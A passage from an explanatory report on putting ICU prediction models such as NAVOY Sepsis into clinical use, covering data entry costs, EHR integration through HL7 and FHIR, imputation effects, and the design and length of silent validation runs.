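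The trial included the silent group to measure accuracy fairly. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. According to the registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2020), the team could assess accuracy only in the standard-care group. Three hours before onset, the model had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.78. These figures are close to those from the Boston archive, which is encouraging because the model had moved to another country and to a unit treating COVID-19 patients. But they come from about half of 304 patients in one hospital, and AlgoDx sponsored the trial, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early Prediction of Sepsis (ExPRESS)*.

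In the abstracts of the *41st International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2022), two of the researchers called the trial the largest clinical trial of a machine learning sepsis model they knew of. It was randomised, but its registered outcomes were accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, and did not include deaths, time to antibiotics or the staff time needed to supply the data.

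Staff probably entered at least some of the Malmö data by hand. In October 2021, after recruitment had ended, Uppsala University's *Algorithm makes it easier to detect sepsis* (2021) described a study with an EHR system, at Södersjukhuset in Stockholm, as the next step. That would be odd if the Malmö software had already been taking its data from the EHR. Typing only the nine bedside values every hour would take staff an estimated 36 minutes a day for each patient, or three hours over a five-day stay.

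AlgoDx then set up a study of automatic retrieval. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Integration of NAVOY® Sepsis in an Electronic Health Record System (GENIUS)* describes an observational study of 1,000 adult ICU patients. Software took each patient's data from the EHR and sent it to the company's cloud service, which analysed it in a simulated environment. Syfrah lists a May 2022 start and a single site. The registry entry marks the study as completed but gives no results, so it does not show whether the model was as accurate on automatically retrieved data as it had been in Malmö.

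### Fewer inputs or an automatic feed

One remedy is to build a model that needs less data. AlgoDx's US product, NAVOYCDS, needs much less. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in July 2024, and Innolitics (2024) reproduces the agency's summary. The product calculates qSOFA, a simple bedside score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low systolic blood pressure and reduced consciousness. It does not contain the neural network, despite the similar name. The breathing rate and blood pressure arrive through a data feed, but a user still has to submit the Glasgow Coma Scale score, because someone has to examine the patient to get it.

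At the other extreme, DeepAISE, a sepsis model for ICUs, automatically takes 65 variables from the EHR every hour, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The table shows how much staff time it would take to enter each model's data by hand, at 10 seconds a value.

| Model | Values to type | One patient, once | 24 patients, once | 24 patients, hourly for a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
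| NAVOYCDS (coma scale only) | 1 | 10 seconds | 4 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| NAVOY Sepsis | 20 | 3.3 minutes | 1.3 hours | 32 hours |
| Atrial fibrillation model | 54 | 9 minutes | 3.6 hours | 86 hours |
| DeepAISE | 65 | 10.8 minutes | 4.3 hours | 104 hours |

The hourly figures are upper limits, since age doesn't change and laboratory results arrive only a few times a day. Even so, typing in just the nine bedside values for NAVOY Sepsis would take 14.4 hours a day across the unit. Reducing the number of inputs makes manual entry manageable for an occasional prediction, but not for a model that runs every hour.

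Automatic extraction replaces the daily work of entering data by hand with a large amount of setup work, which is rarely measured. *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system* reports that Swiss acute care hospitals spent an average of 198 hours each, ranging from 55 to 437, on installing software that searches patient records for pneumonia caught in hospital. This time covered extracting and checking the data, installing the code and testing it. All the hospitals had to recheck the input data after comparing the software's results with patient records that staff had reviewed by hand.

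In 198 hours, a person could type the 54 atrial fibrillation inputs once each for 1,320 patients, so a small ICU running that model once per stay might take years to recover the time spent automating data entry. For NAVOY Sepsis, typing the nine bedside values for 24 patients would take the same 198 hours in two weeks. The comparison is rough because the Swiss software looks for past infections across the hospital, and a live ICU feed would probably take longer to build and would need maintenance. IT staff do most of the work of building a feed, while typing takes time from whoever is at the bedside.

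Automation can also reduce the cost of research. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes PRECISE, a randomised trial of treatment recommendations in sepsis that runs entirely inside the EHR. Software finds eligible patients, assigns them to a group and delivers the recommendation, so the trial needs far fewer staff than one that screens and enrols patients by hand.

Some ICU equipment has no network connection, so an automatic feed can't reach it. Nitayavardhana and colleagues tested a method in which staff photographed the screens of monitors, ventilators and other devices with a phone, and software read the numbers from the photographs. This cut the average entry time from 6.0 to 3.4 minutes a patient, and the software read 96.9% of the values correctly. At that rate, one or two of 54 inputs would be wrong or missing. The study can't show whether typing is more accurate,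 because the researchers judged the software against manually reviewed values. Staff also still have to walk to each bed to take the pictures.

### Language models that read notes

Some useful information exists only in free text. A doctor may write that a patient seems confused, or that a fever is probably a reaction to a drug, without filling in any field that a prediction model can use. A language model can turn the note into a structured value.

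For SEP-1 quality reporting, staff normally read through each patient's record to work out, for example, when sepsis began and whether antibiotics came in time. Noori and colleagues describe an 89-day pilot at the University of California, San Diego that used language models for this task. The team ran the models 3,766 times for 60 patients, or about 63 times per patient. When they ran the models repeatedly on the same material, the answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average.

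That figure measures consistency, not accuracy. If a model misread the same abbreviation in the same way every time, its runs would agree 100% of the time and every answer would be wrong. Low agreement would still have been a clear warning, because a model that gives two different answers to one question must be wrong at least once. To measure accuracy, a team has to compare the model's answers with those of people who have read the same records.

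The company Clariyon compared the conclusions of its own sepsis reporting tool with those of expert reviewers. They matched in 92% of cases, according to Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication. In the other 8%, either the tool or the reviewers could have been wrong. The tool affected how well doctors complied with SEP-1 but made no significant difference to ICU admissions or deaths within 30 days.

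Reporting is also easier than supplying a live prediction model because it takes place after the care is over, when the notes are complete and somebody can check a doubtful answer. A prediction at 3 a.m. can use only the notes written by then, and a busy doctor may not write up a 2 a.m. examination until the end of the shift. If a language model misread a note, the error would also pass straight into the risk score unnoticed. Language models are therefore better suited to filling in slow-changing facts, such as chronic illnesses, than to replacing hourly vital signs.

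AI scribes, which listen to a conversation and draft a clinical note from it, reduce the time doctors spend writing, but few of the values in the table above come up in conversation. Eighteen of NAVOY Sepsis's 20 inputs are measurements, scores or treatments that change over time, and most of them come from a device or a laboratory. Many ICU patients can't talk because they are sedated or have a breathing tube, but a scribe could be useful on the ward round, where doctors and nurses discuss the patient aloud. A language model could then look for relevant facts in the note, though a clinician would still have to check the note before anything in it reached a prediction model.

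### When manual entry is still reasonable

Manual entry makes sense when there is little to type. A pilot that enters 20 values once a day for 50 patients over four days needs about 11 hours of typing, far less than even the fastest Swiss hospital spent on its software. If the staff find the predictions useless, the hospital has lost 11 hours rather than several months of IT work. Manual entry can also be worthwhile for a model that runs once per stay, provided the result changes a decision, or for a single value that requires judgement at the bedside, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. It is better, though, for nurses to record such a value once in the EHR and have the software collect it from there.

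A hospital that pilots a model with manual data entry should give the typing to research staff where it can, time them, and have a second person re-enter a sample of the values to find out how many are wrong. Manual entry may also make the model look more accurate than it would be with an automatic feed. Someone who types in a blood pressure of 20 will usually notice and correct it, so the model may receive cleaner data than the feed would provide. The person typing also looks closely at each patient's results, and may notice a deterioration that the model then gets credit for predicting. The pilot can show whether clinicians understand a prediction and would act on it, but the hospital has to test the model's accuracy again once the data come from the EHR.

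## Connecting the model to the electronic health record

With an automatic feed, staff don't have to type in values, but each value still passes through several systems before it affects a risk score, and any of them can delay, change or lose it. The hospital also has to decide whether to run the model inside the EHR vendor's software or outside it.

### The path of one lactate result

Suppose a nurse draws arterial blood at 03:00 from a patient whose lactate is rising. The unit has a sepsis model that runs every 15 minutes and its own blood gas analyser, which measures lactate, oxygen and acidity. The times below are illustrative and assume that nothing goes wrong.

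| Step | Time | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: the analyser reads 4.1 mmol/L | 03:04 | The sample stands too long, and its blood cells keep producing lactate and raise the reading |
| Validation: staff or software confirm the reading and the patient's identity | 03:05 | The nurse skips the wristband scan, and the result has no patient attached |
| Storage: the laboratory system files the result | 03:06 | The result stays in a system that the model cannot reach |
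| Interface message: the laboratory system sends the result to the EHR | 03:07 | The connection drops, and messages pile up in a queue |
| Translation: software matches the laboratory's code to the model's lactate input | 03:07 | The code is new and matches nothing |
| Input calculation: software works out the latest lactate and the change since the last one | 03:15 | An older sample that arrived late counts as the latest |
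| Scoring: the model calculates the risk | 03:16 | The run fails, and the previous score stays in place |
| Display: the score appears on the patient list | 03:17 | The score has no time beside it, so an old one looks current |

A new value spends eight of the 17 minutes waiting for the model's next run. The average wait is half the interval between runs, or 7.5 minutes for this model and 30 minutes for one that runs hourly. Running the model whenever a new value arrives would end the wait, but at 1,000 data points per patient per hour, a 24-bed unit would trigger nearly seven runs a second. A team could instead run the model only when one of a few important results, such as lactate, arrives or when a clinician opens the patient's record.

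Validation usually delays vital signs longer than lactate results. In many ICUs the monitor sends readings every minute, but they enter the official record only when a nurse confirms them, often once an hour. Unconfirmed readings are more current but include false ones, such as the blood pressure spike when a nurse flushes the arterial line. The model should receive whichever kind of reading it was trained on.

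Many ICUs have their own record system, separate from the hospital's EHR, and this can stop a project altogether. D’Hondt, Ashby and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning*, interviewed staff at 17 hospitals and seven medical technology companies, more than half of them in Belgium. Only one hospital had a joined ICU system and EHR. Eight had two separate systems, five had an EHR and no ICU system, and the arrangement at three was unclear. Staff typically moved ICU data into the EHR as a PDF, which people can read but a prediction model cannot easily use.

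Errors in matching the record's data to the model's inputs are the hardest to see. A hospital may have separate codes for lactate measured by the ICU's analyser, by the central laboratory and in spinal fluid, and somebody has to decide which of them the model should use. Units can also be mixed up, as they can when staff enter values by hand. A lactate of 4.1 mmol/L is 37 mg/dL, so a model trained in mg/dL that received 4.1 would treat the value as normal, and staff would be unlikely to notice the missing alert.

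### HL7 and FHIR

Health Level Seven International (HL7) is a standards organisation whose formats most hospitals use to move data between systems. HL7 version 2, which dates from the late 1980s, sends a message when something happens, such as an admission or a new result. The line of the message that carries the lactate could look like this:

`OBX|1|NM|LACA^Lactate arterial^L||4.1|mmol/L|0.5-2.0|H|||F`

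Vertical bars separate the fields. NM means the value is a number, LACA is the laboratory's own code, and the L after the name marks that code as local. The value, unit and normal range follow. H means high and F means final; a corrected result would have C instead of F. Since each hospital picks its own codes and fills in the optional fields differently, two hospitals can both follow the standard and still need different translation software.

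FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), HL7's newer standard, works more like a website. Outside software requests what it needs from the EHR's server, such as a patient's lactate results from the past 24 hours, and receives structured records with labelled fields for the test, value, unit and status. Separate fields hold the time of the sample and the time the laboratory released the result. FHIR allows local codes but works best with shared catalogues such as LOINC, in which arterial lactate has the number 2518-9.

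An HL7 version 2 feed sends data as they become available, whereas software using FHIR usually has to request them. A service that separately requested 20 inputs for each of 24 patients every 15 minutes would make 46,080 requests a day, and most would return no new data. Developers can reduce this number by grouping requests, or by using an HL7 feed for fast-changing values and FHIR for the rest. EHRs also tend to let outside software read more data than it can write, so displaying a score in the EHR can be harder than collecting the inputs.

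*Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a working model from outside intensive care that predicts whether a genetic test for blood disorders will find a disease-causing variant. The model collects data from Epic's EHR through FHIR, runs on Microsoft's cloud service and shows its prediction as an EHR alert. It needs data only once per test, which is much less demanding than scoring every patient in a full ICU around the clock.

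### Four routes

A hospital can use the model that comes with its EHR by switching it on, linking its local codes and setting the threshold. *Healthcare AI Infrastructure Overview* explains that Epic holds its live clinical data in a database called Chronicles, behind the programs that staff use. A vendor's model can work directly with both the database and those programs. However, the hospital has little say over the method, and the vendor may have trained the model on very different patients, as Michigan found with Epic's first sepsis model.

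A hospital can run its own model in the EHR vendor's platform, where the vendor's software collects the inputs, runs the model and files the score. This keeps the connection simple, but the platform limits the kinds of models the hospital can use. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a paper on a hospital system called Sepsis Watch, EHRs often cannot run complex models without significant investment in infrastructure.

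The model can run as a service outside the EHR, on the hospital's own servers or in a company's cloud. It receives data through HL7 or FHIR and sends back a score. Such a service can use any modeling method and take data that the EHR never stores, such as the continuous trace from a monitor. But sending patient data to a company raises legal questions. Several hospitals told D'Hondt and colleagues they had trouble with such services, and at least four or five agreements were stuck over data protection.

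The score can appear in a separate program or web page. Developers can then design the screen freely, but staff have to remember to open it and find the right patient. Opening the application from inside the EHR, with the patient already selected, reduces that work and the risk of reading the wrong patient's score.

The table compares the routes. The times are rough estimates for a hospital with capable IT staff.

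| Route | Time to first live score | Control over the model | Dependence on the EHR vendor | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own model | Weeks to months | Little | High | Vendor updates the model; hospital keeps local codes linked |
| Custom model in vendor's platform | Months | High, within the platform's limits | High | Hospital maintains the model; vendor maintains the platform |
| Outside service | Months to more than a year | High if the hospital built it, otherwise little | Moderate, for data access and display | Hospital or company maintains the model and the feed |
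| Separate application | Days with manual entry, otherwise as for an outside service | As for an outside service | Low to moderate | As for an outside service, plus logins and the screen |

Purchased models still need local work. One company told D'Hondt and colleagues that adapting its predictions to each ICU required long development times.

For a common prediction such as sepsis, the vendor's model is worth testing first, since little is lost if it performs poorly. An ICU with its own record system may not be able to do this, because the EHR holds only the data that staff or software pass on. In *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review of 417 studies, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026) concluded that ICU tools depend more on continuously combining data from many sources, while emergency department tools depend more on quick, usable output. That favours a service outside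 the EHR for intensive care, provided the hospital can maintain the data feed.

### What hospitals use and what a connection costs

Most US hospitals take the vendor's route, often alongside others. In a 2024 survey reported by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals had predictive AI connected to their EHR, up from 66% a year earlier. The hospitals that used it named these sources:

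| Who developed the models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EHR vendor | 79% | 80% |
| Another company | 59% | 52% |
| The hospital itself | 54% | 50% |

Multiplying the 2024 figures by 71% suggests that about 57% of all hospitals used a vendor's model and 36% used one of their own. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% of users in the 2023 survey relied on the EHR vendor alone and 26% used all three sources.

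These much higher numbers can't be compared directly with the handful of ICU models that Berkhout and colleagues found at the bedside, because the survey counted any prediction tool anywhere in the hospital, including software that predicts missed appointments and older scores such as APACHE IV. It also recorded who developed a model but not where it runs, so a hospital's own model could be inside or outside the vendor's platform. Only 51% of hospitals responded, although Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

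Among hospitals using the market-leading vendor's EHR, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors. Part of this gap may come from differences in hospitals' size and money, as only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a group. Even health systems that adopted AI early often rely on their EHR vendor. Of 20 interviewed for *A survey of extant organizational and computational setups*, 12 developed and ran their models in the vendor's own set-up.

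Hospitals may be growing less patient with their EHR vendors. Fierce Healthcare's *Reliance on EHR vendors' tech roadmap slows down AI progress* reports a 2026 survey in which 22% of organisations would wait for an AI feature from their EHR vendor, down from 52% in 2025. Respondents chose between waiting 18 months and getting another company's product in three months with a guaranteed return on investment, though real products rarely come with such a guarantee. Using more suppliers also brings difficulties. TechTarget's *Balancing health AI management with growing vendor sprawl* covers a survey of more than 60 senior technology leaders, 69% of whom called vendor management and integration a top obstacle.

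Good figures for the cost of connecting one model are scarce. The best-known comes from Duke University. In *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) put the cost of validating a kidney disease tool and fitting it into clinical work at $217,138. They estimated that spreading it to every multihospital system in the US would cost $38.8 million, about 179 times as much. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024) still relied on this figure seven years later in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*. They explained that hospitals customise their EHRs so heavily that each new site has to standardise its data again.

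The Duke tool identified patients to refer to a kidney specialist, so it did not need a feed that worked every minute of the night. An ICU model probably costs more to connect. Other published figures are assumptions from economic models:

- *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* assumed $1 million in the first year, for software integration, training and compliance, and $200,000 a year after that. It concerned cancer care.
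- *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* used about $890 per monitored admission for a Korean ICU model that predicts death. The developer supplied the figure, basing it on what Korean insurance pays for remote monitoring on wards. At that price, an ICU with 1,000 admissions a year would pay $890,000 annually.

A vendor's model avoids much of the connection cost, but its price can rise. In KLAS's *Epic AI*, a 2026 customer study of all of Epic's AI products, a hospital director said that "the first year is much cheaper than year two".

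### Why live data differ from archived data

Several ordinary events in hospital work make live data differ from the cleaned and complete records in an archive.

**Late and backdated charting.** A nurse counts a patient's breaths at 02:00, deals with an emergency in the next bed, and enters the number at 03:30 with the time 02:00. The archive lists the value at 02:00, but a live model could not have used it before 03:30. A developer who tests on the archive without noticing this lets the model use the value 90 minutes earlier than it could in practice.

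A test on archived data can miss false alerts caused by laboratory results that were later corrected. Suppose a live model raises an alert at 03:16 because of a lactate of 4.1. At 03:40 the laboratory discovers that the result belonged to the patient in the next bed and replaces it with 1.4. If the archive keeps only the corrected value, the test won't show the false alert.

A lactate result can be missing because nobody ordered the test, the sample is still in the laboratory, or the blood clotted in the tube. Archived data often don't show which reason applies, and researchers can leave out patients whose records are incomplete. D'Hondt and colleagues, for example, dropped entries that lacked the values needed to grade kidney injury. A model in live use still has to score such a patient or clearly show staff that it has no score.

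When a laboratory replaces an analyser, its code for the lactate test may change overnight, for example from LACA to LACT2. If nobody updates the translation table, the model stops receiving lactate results without any error message. NIH's *BD2K EHR Data Methods for Research* (2015), a workshop summary, described changes in test names and reference ranges as common and noted that extracting the data takes custom programming for each site and vendor.

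Developers can remove part of the difference between archived and live data before they install the model in a hospital. Many archives, including MIMIC, record both when staff took a laboratory sample and when the result became available. Using the availability time keeps the model from receiving results earlier than it would in practice. Once the live feed exists, the team can save everything it delivers for a few weeks, recalculate the same patients' inputs from the archive, and count how often the two differ. Any input that frequently differs needs repair or removal.

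### Filling the gaps changes who is flagged

Most ICU values are missing at any given hour. In *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied 40,336 ICU patients from two US hospital systems whose hourly records were 72% empty. Of 26 laboratory tests, 25 were absent from more than 90% of patient-hours. The median gap between consecutive laboratory measurements was five hours, and the longest was 326 hours, or nearly two weeks.

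Many models cannot accept missing values, so software has to fill them in, which is known as imputation. It might use the average for all patients, carry the patient's last value forward, or estimate the missing value from the patient's other measurements. Siddappa and colleagues compared nine such methods, plus a model that accepts missing values. They trained the same type of sepsis model with each method and counted the 10% of patients with the highest scores as flagged.

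Eight of the nine methods, all except carrying the last value forward, had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.80, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Yet they flagged different patients. Among the methods with no significant difference in AUROC, the two that differed most each flagged 1,211 of the 12,101 test patients. Based on the published overlap, only about 826 patients were on both lists, so nearly a third of the patients on each list were absent from the other.

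This hardly affects AUROC, which depends only on how patients with sepsis rank against patients without it. Roughly seven in ten flagged patients never developed sepsis. If a different method swaps those patients for others without sepsis, AUROC can stay the same while nurses visit different beds. Agreement was better for patients who did have sepsis, so changing the method mostly replaced one set of false alarms with another. That is less worrying than it first sounds, but it still matters to staff, who would see the model's behaviour change for no visible reason.

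Carrying the last value forward, the most natural method for a live feed, had the highest AUROC, at 0.82, but its list shared only about 57% to 62% of patients with any other method's list. One explanation is that doctors order tests when they are worried, so the last result is often abnormal and carrying it forward preserves a useful warning. Another is that one bad result makes a recovering patient look ill for hours. The timing of the alerts gives some support to the second explanation. In one comparison, among sepsis patients flagged only by this method, alerts that preceded onset came a median of five hours before it, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients flagged by both methods.

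For each model, the experiment filled in missing values the same way in training and testing. A hospital could easily get worse results by training a model on data filled in with averages and then connecting it to a feed that fills in zeros. The team should therefore deploy the same filling method with the model, and compare which patients are flagged before and after any change to that method.

### Models that learn from how often staff measure

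A model can also use gaps in the data as information, because when and how often staff take measurements or order tests partly reflects how worried they are. The drawback is that these habits differ between hospitals.

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 patients from the Boston archive to predict death in hospital from a patient's first 48 hours in the ICU. He then tested the models on later patients from the same hospital and on patients from 204 other US hospitals.

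| What the model used | AUROC, same hospital, later patients | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Values, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends improved predictions everywhere. Measurement patterns helped a little in Boston and not at all elsewhere, and they made predictions slightly worse when each of the other hospitals counted equally. When Pike trained on the other hospitals instead, measurement patterns improved predictions both in Boston and at hospitals left out of the training, even after he cut the training group to 7,762 patients. He suggests that including a variety of measuring habits in the training data matters more than including more patients.

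Pike also imitated a broken feed by deleting the last 12 hours of data. To isolate the effect of losing recent data, he compared this with deleting the same number of measurements at random. He measured prediction error by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions and started at about 0.29 for both models. On the 204 hospitals, losing recent data raised the error by 0.007 for the model with trends and 0.032 for the more sophisticated model with measurement patterns. A stalled interface would thus add over four times as much error to the more sophisticated model, because its inputs would look as though staff had stopped worrying about the patient. This would be a more extreme version of what happened in Bern, where risk estimates fell as laboratory results aged.

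Retraining on sparser data restored the benefit of measurement patterns but made the model worse on complete records. A hospital whose staff permanently measure less often could reasonably retrain the model. For an occasional outage, it would do better to switch to a simpler model that depends less on timing, or to show no score until the data return.

### How much accuracy a new setting costs

D'Hondt and colleagues held 29 interviews with 40 people between May and December 2020, which also covered why AI was so rare in intensive care. None of the 17 hospitals had an AI component built into its ICU's systems or routine. Two interviewees mentioned a device with built-in analytics, and one of these devices sat unused because nobody knew how to use it. Nine interviewees cited a need for more data, and nine said that models did not carry over to other settings. Seven mentioned the difference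 between clean research data and real patient data, seven mentioned privacy, and seven mentioned a culture in which the doctor knows best. Only one named the difficulty of connecting systems, although almost none of the hospitals had an integrated record.

The researchers concluded that the barriers are mostly technical. That is a fair conclusion for the people they asked, but the sample was small, and those who agreed to talk about data innovation were probably keener on it than their colleagues. Few of the hospitals had got far enough to face the later problems with alerts and staffing.

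They then measured some of the problems on MIMIC-III, the older Boston archive. One model predicted kidney injury within seven days of ICU admission, and seven others predicted whether patients would return to the ICU. With all the data available, the kidney model's AUROC was 0.86, and the readmission models' AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.84.

| Change | Experiment | Kidney injury model | Readmission models |
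|---|---|---|---|
| Drift over time | Train on patients from before about 2008, test on later ones | 0.70 (down 0.16) | Down 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Lost input | Train without urine output | 0.75 (down 0.11) | Not tested |
| Scarce data | Train on a small sample | As low as 0.66 (down 0.20) | Little gain beyond 40% of the data |
| Changed setting | Train on white patients, test on Black or Latinx patients | 0.78 and 0.79 (down 0.08 and 0.07) | Down 0 to 0.05 |

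The Boston hospital changed its ICU record system in about 2008, and D'Hondt and colleagues used the change to separate early patients from late ones. The 0.16 loss from drift therefore combines the effects of changes in patients, treatment and recording. Some of the loss also comes from having less training data, because the early group was smaller than the full training set and the kidney model was still improving with more data. The figure is still a useful warning of what can happen when a hospital replaces its record system.

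The researchers acknowledge that testing a model across ethnic groups is a weak substitute for testing it at a new hospital, because all the patients had the same doctors, laboratory and software. Moving the model to another hospital would change those too, and the loss in performance could be larger.

The urine experiment estimated how long a hospital would wait to benefit from a new measuring device. A model trained from scratch with urine output needed about 21% of the data to match the old model, which was trained on all the data without urine output. That is roughly 7,000 to 9,000 ICU stays, or seven to nine years for a unit that admits 1,000 patients a year. Starting from the old model and adjusting part of it reduced the requirement to just under 18%, which would save such a unit about a year. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of adding urine output, because urine output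 is also one of the criteria that define kidney injury. The experiment also did not cover a feed that fails suddenly, when a model trained with urine output has to work without it before anyone can retrain it.

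## Testing silently, getting approval and setting the alert threshold

D'Hondt and colleagues could only simulate a new setting, by dividing up one hospital's archive. A hospital that has connected a model to its EHR can run it silently on its own patients, which tests the model and the data feed together. The run also gives the hospital the figures it needs to set an alert threshold. The model may also need regulatory approval, because US regulators treat most software that warns of sepsis or sudden deterioration as a medical device.

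### A fault that only live data exposed

Doctors and engineers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC on archived data was 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how they then ran it on new patients from August to December 2020, while the clinical team treated the children as usual and separate researchers recorded the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

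The researchers first suspected that the cause was a difference in patients, who were younger than those in the archive and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Changing how the model used age and side never raised the AUROC above 0.57. The main cause was the file format. The training images were processed JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

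They then retrained the model on the old and new patients together and tested it in a second silent run on 711 more kidneys. The first run's patients could no longer give an independent test because the team had used them to find and fix the fault. The AUROC was 0.91, as good as on the archive, but the specificity had fallen from 0.69 to 0.54. If the team had checked only the AUROC, they would have missed that the model now wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys instead of 31%.

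An ICU model that reads numbers from the EHR will not have this problem, but a wrong laboratory code or unit can do the same damage.

### Planning the run

AlgoDx, the company behind NAVOY Sepsis, has also built a model that predicts moderate or severe kidney injury in ICU patients 12 hours ahead. The model uses 22 inputs and makes a new prediction every hour. In *A Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Acute Kidney Injury in Intensive Care Unit*, Persson, Grünwald and colleagues (2023) plan an initial silent period at each hospital that installs it. They will compare the predictions with the actual onset of kidney injury and recalibrate the model before it goes live.

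The plan is sensible but takes up only two sentences, and sets no length, number of events or stopping rule. That is common. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed models, found that methods for silent testing vary and that no standard exists. A hospital therefore has to write its own procedure, which could look like this:

1. **Freeze the model and write down the plan.** The plan names the model version, the definition of the event, the candidate thresholds and the worst result the hospital would accept. If anyone changes the model later, the count of events starts again.
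2. **Hide the output.** The software stores each score where the treating staff can't see it. A planned US study of a kidney injury score for children, registered as ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prospective Validation of AKI Prediction*, will do this with data that arrive through FHIR.
3. **Check the feed first.** For the first two weeks, somebody compares a sample of the model's inputs with the patients' charts every day. This needs no events, and it catches faults like Toronto's early.
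4. **Collect events and total the results monthly.** Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months with a model that predicts length of stay for children with heart disease, as described in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The run covered 1,052 admissions. A sudden bad month points to a change in the feed or the patients.
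5. **Review individual cases.** Two clinicians who did not treat the patients read the records of every missed event and a random sample of false alerts, and a third settles disagreements.
6. **Decide** whether to go live, repair the model and repeat the run, or stop.

The reviewers should work in weekly batches, after the period each prediction covers has passed. If they watched the scores live, they might see a high score for a patient whom nobody was treating, and would have to choose between alerting the clinicians, which would break the silent test, and withholding a possible warning. They should also sort the errors by cause. An alert may look false because the model was wrong, an input was wrong, or the rule that defines the event missed a patient who really had it.

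*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring calibration, expected alert frequency, positive predictive value and results for subgroups of patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of heart-rhythm treatment, adds delays, missing inputs and how often the model meets patients it was not built for. For an ICU model, the log could contain the following:

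| What to log | What to compare it with | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each input, with the time of the sample and the time it arrived | The same patient's record a week later | Late charting, a wrong code or a wrong unit |
| Hours without a score, and the reason | The share of patients the developers left out | The model does not cover some of the unit's patients |
| Every score | The spread of scores on archived data | Different patients or a broken input |
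| How often the event followed at each level of risk | Calibration on archived data | The model needs recalibrating |
| Alerts at each candidate threshold | The staff time available | The threshold is too low |
| Time of the event and of the first related order | Lead time on archived data | Alerts arrive after staff already suspect the problem |

For the NAVOY kidney model, the archived results to match are a sensitivity of 0.79, a specificity of 0.87 and a positive predictive value of 0.63, all measured on patients held out of training. The second row of the table matters particularly here because Persson and colleagues included only patients with at least one measurement of every input, but a real ICU will also admit patients who never have a bilirubin test or an arterial blood sample.

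### How long the run should last

Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of about 80% and wants to know it to within 10 percentage points. The usual formula for the number of events is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the margin and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or 62 events. In a unit with 80 events a year, 62 events take about nine months.

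| Margin around 80% sensitivity | Events needed | Time at 80 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 28 | 4 months |
| ±10 points | 62 | 9 months |
| ±5 points | 246 | 3 years |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as long. If the model catches 50 of 62 events in nine months, its true sensitivity could still plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 89%. If the hospital also wants to know whether the model works equally well for men and women, it needs 62 events in each group.

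Most silent runs are shorter than nine months. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in adult hospitals* found that they lasted from two weeks to ten months, with an average of 4.4 months. In the unit with 80 events a year, a run of average length would yield 29 events and a margin of about 15 points. Most of the reviewed models covered more patients than one ICU does, so their runs may have included enough events. The groups that reported lower hospital mortality had run their models silently for only about 2.7 months on average, if at all, but all of them also ran a small trial for about ten months. A shorter silent run followed by a cautious start in one unit may therefore be a reasonable alternative, though the review covered too few groups to show that it is better.

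The wait is shorter when the event is more common. In Persson and colleagues' data, 22% of ICU patients had moderate or severe kidney injury, a share they chose to match Nordic units. At that rate, a unit with 1,000 admissions a year would reach 62 events in under four months. AlgoDx's Swedish validation, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Clinical Validation of NAVOY® Acute Kidney Injury in Swedish ICU Patients*, reused the 304 patients from the Malmö sepsis trial. If 22% of them had kidney injury, there would be about 67 events, just enough for the 10-point margin. AlgoDx had not published the results when Persson and colleagues' paper appeared.

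Several similar units can also pool their events. Three units with 80 events a year each would need three months, although each unit still has to check its own data feed.

The team should stop the test at the number of events it chose in advance. If it stops as soon as the results look good, it will tend to overestimate the model, because results can look good by chance. It can stop early if the results are bad. For example, if the model has caught only 10 of the first 20 events, its true sensitivity is very unlikely to be 80%, since a model with that sensitivity would catch 10 or fewer less than once in 300 tries.

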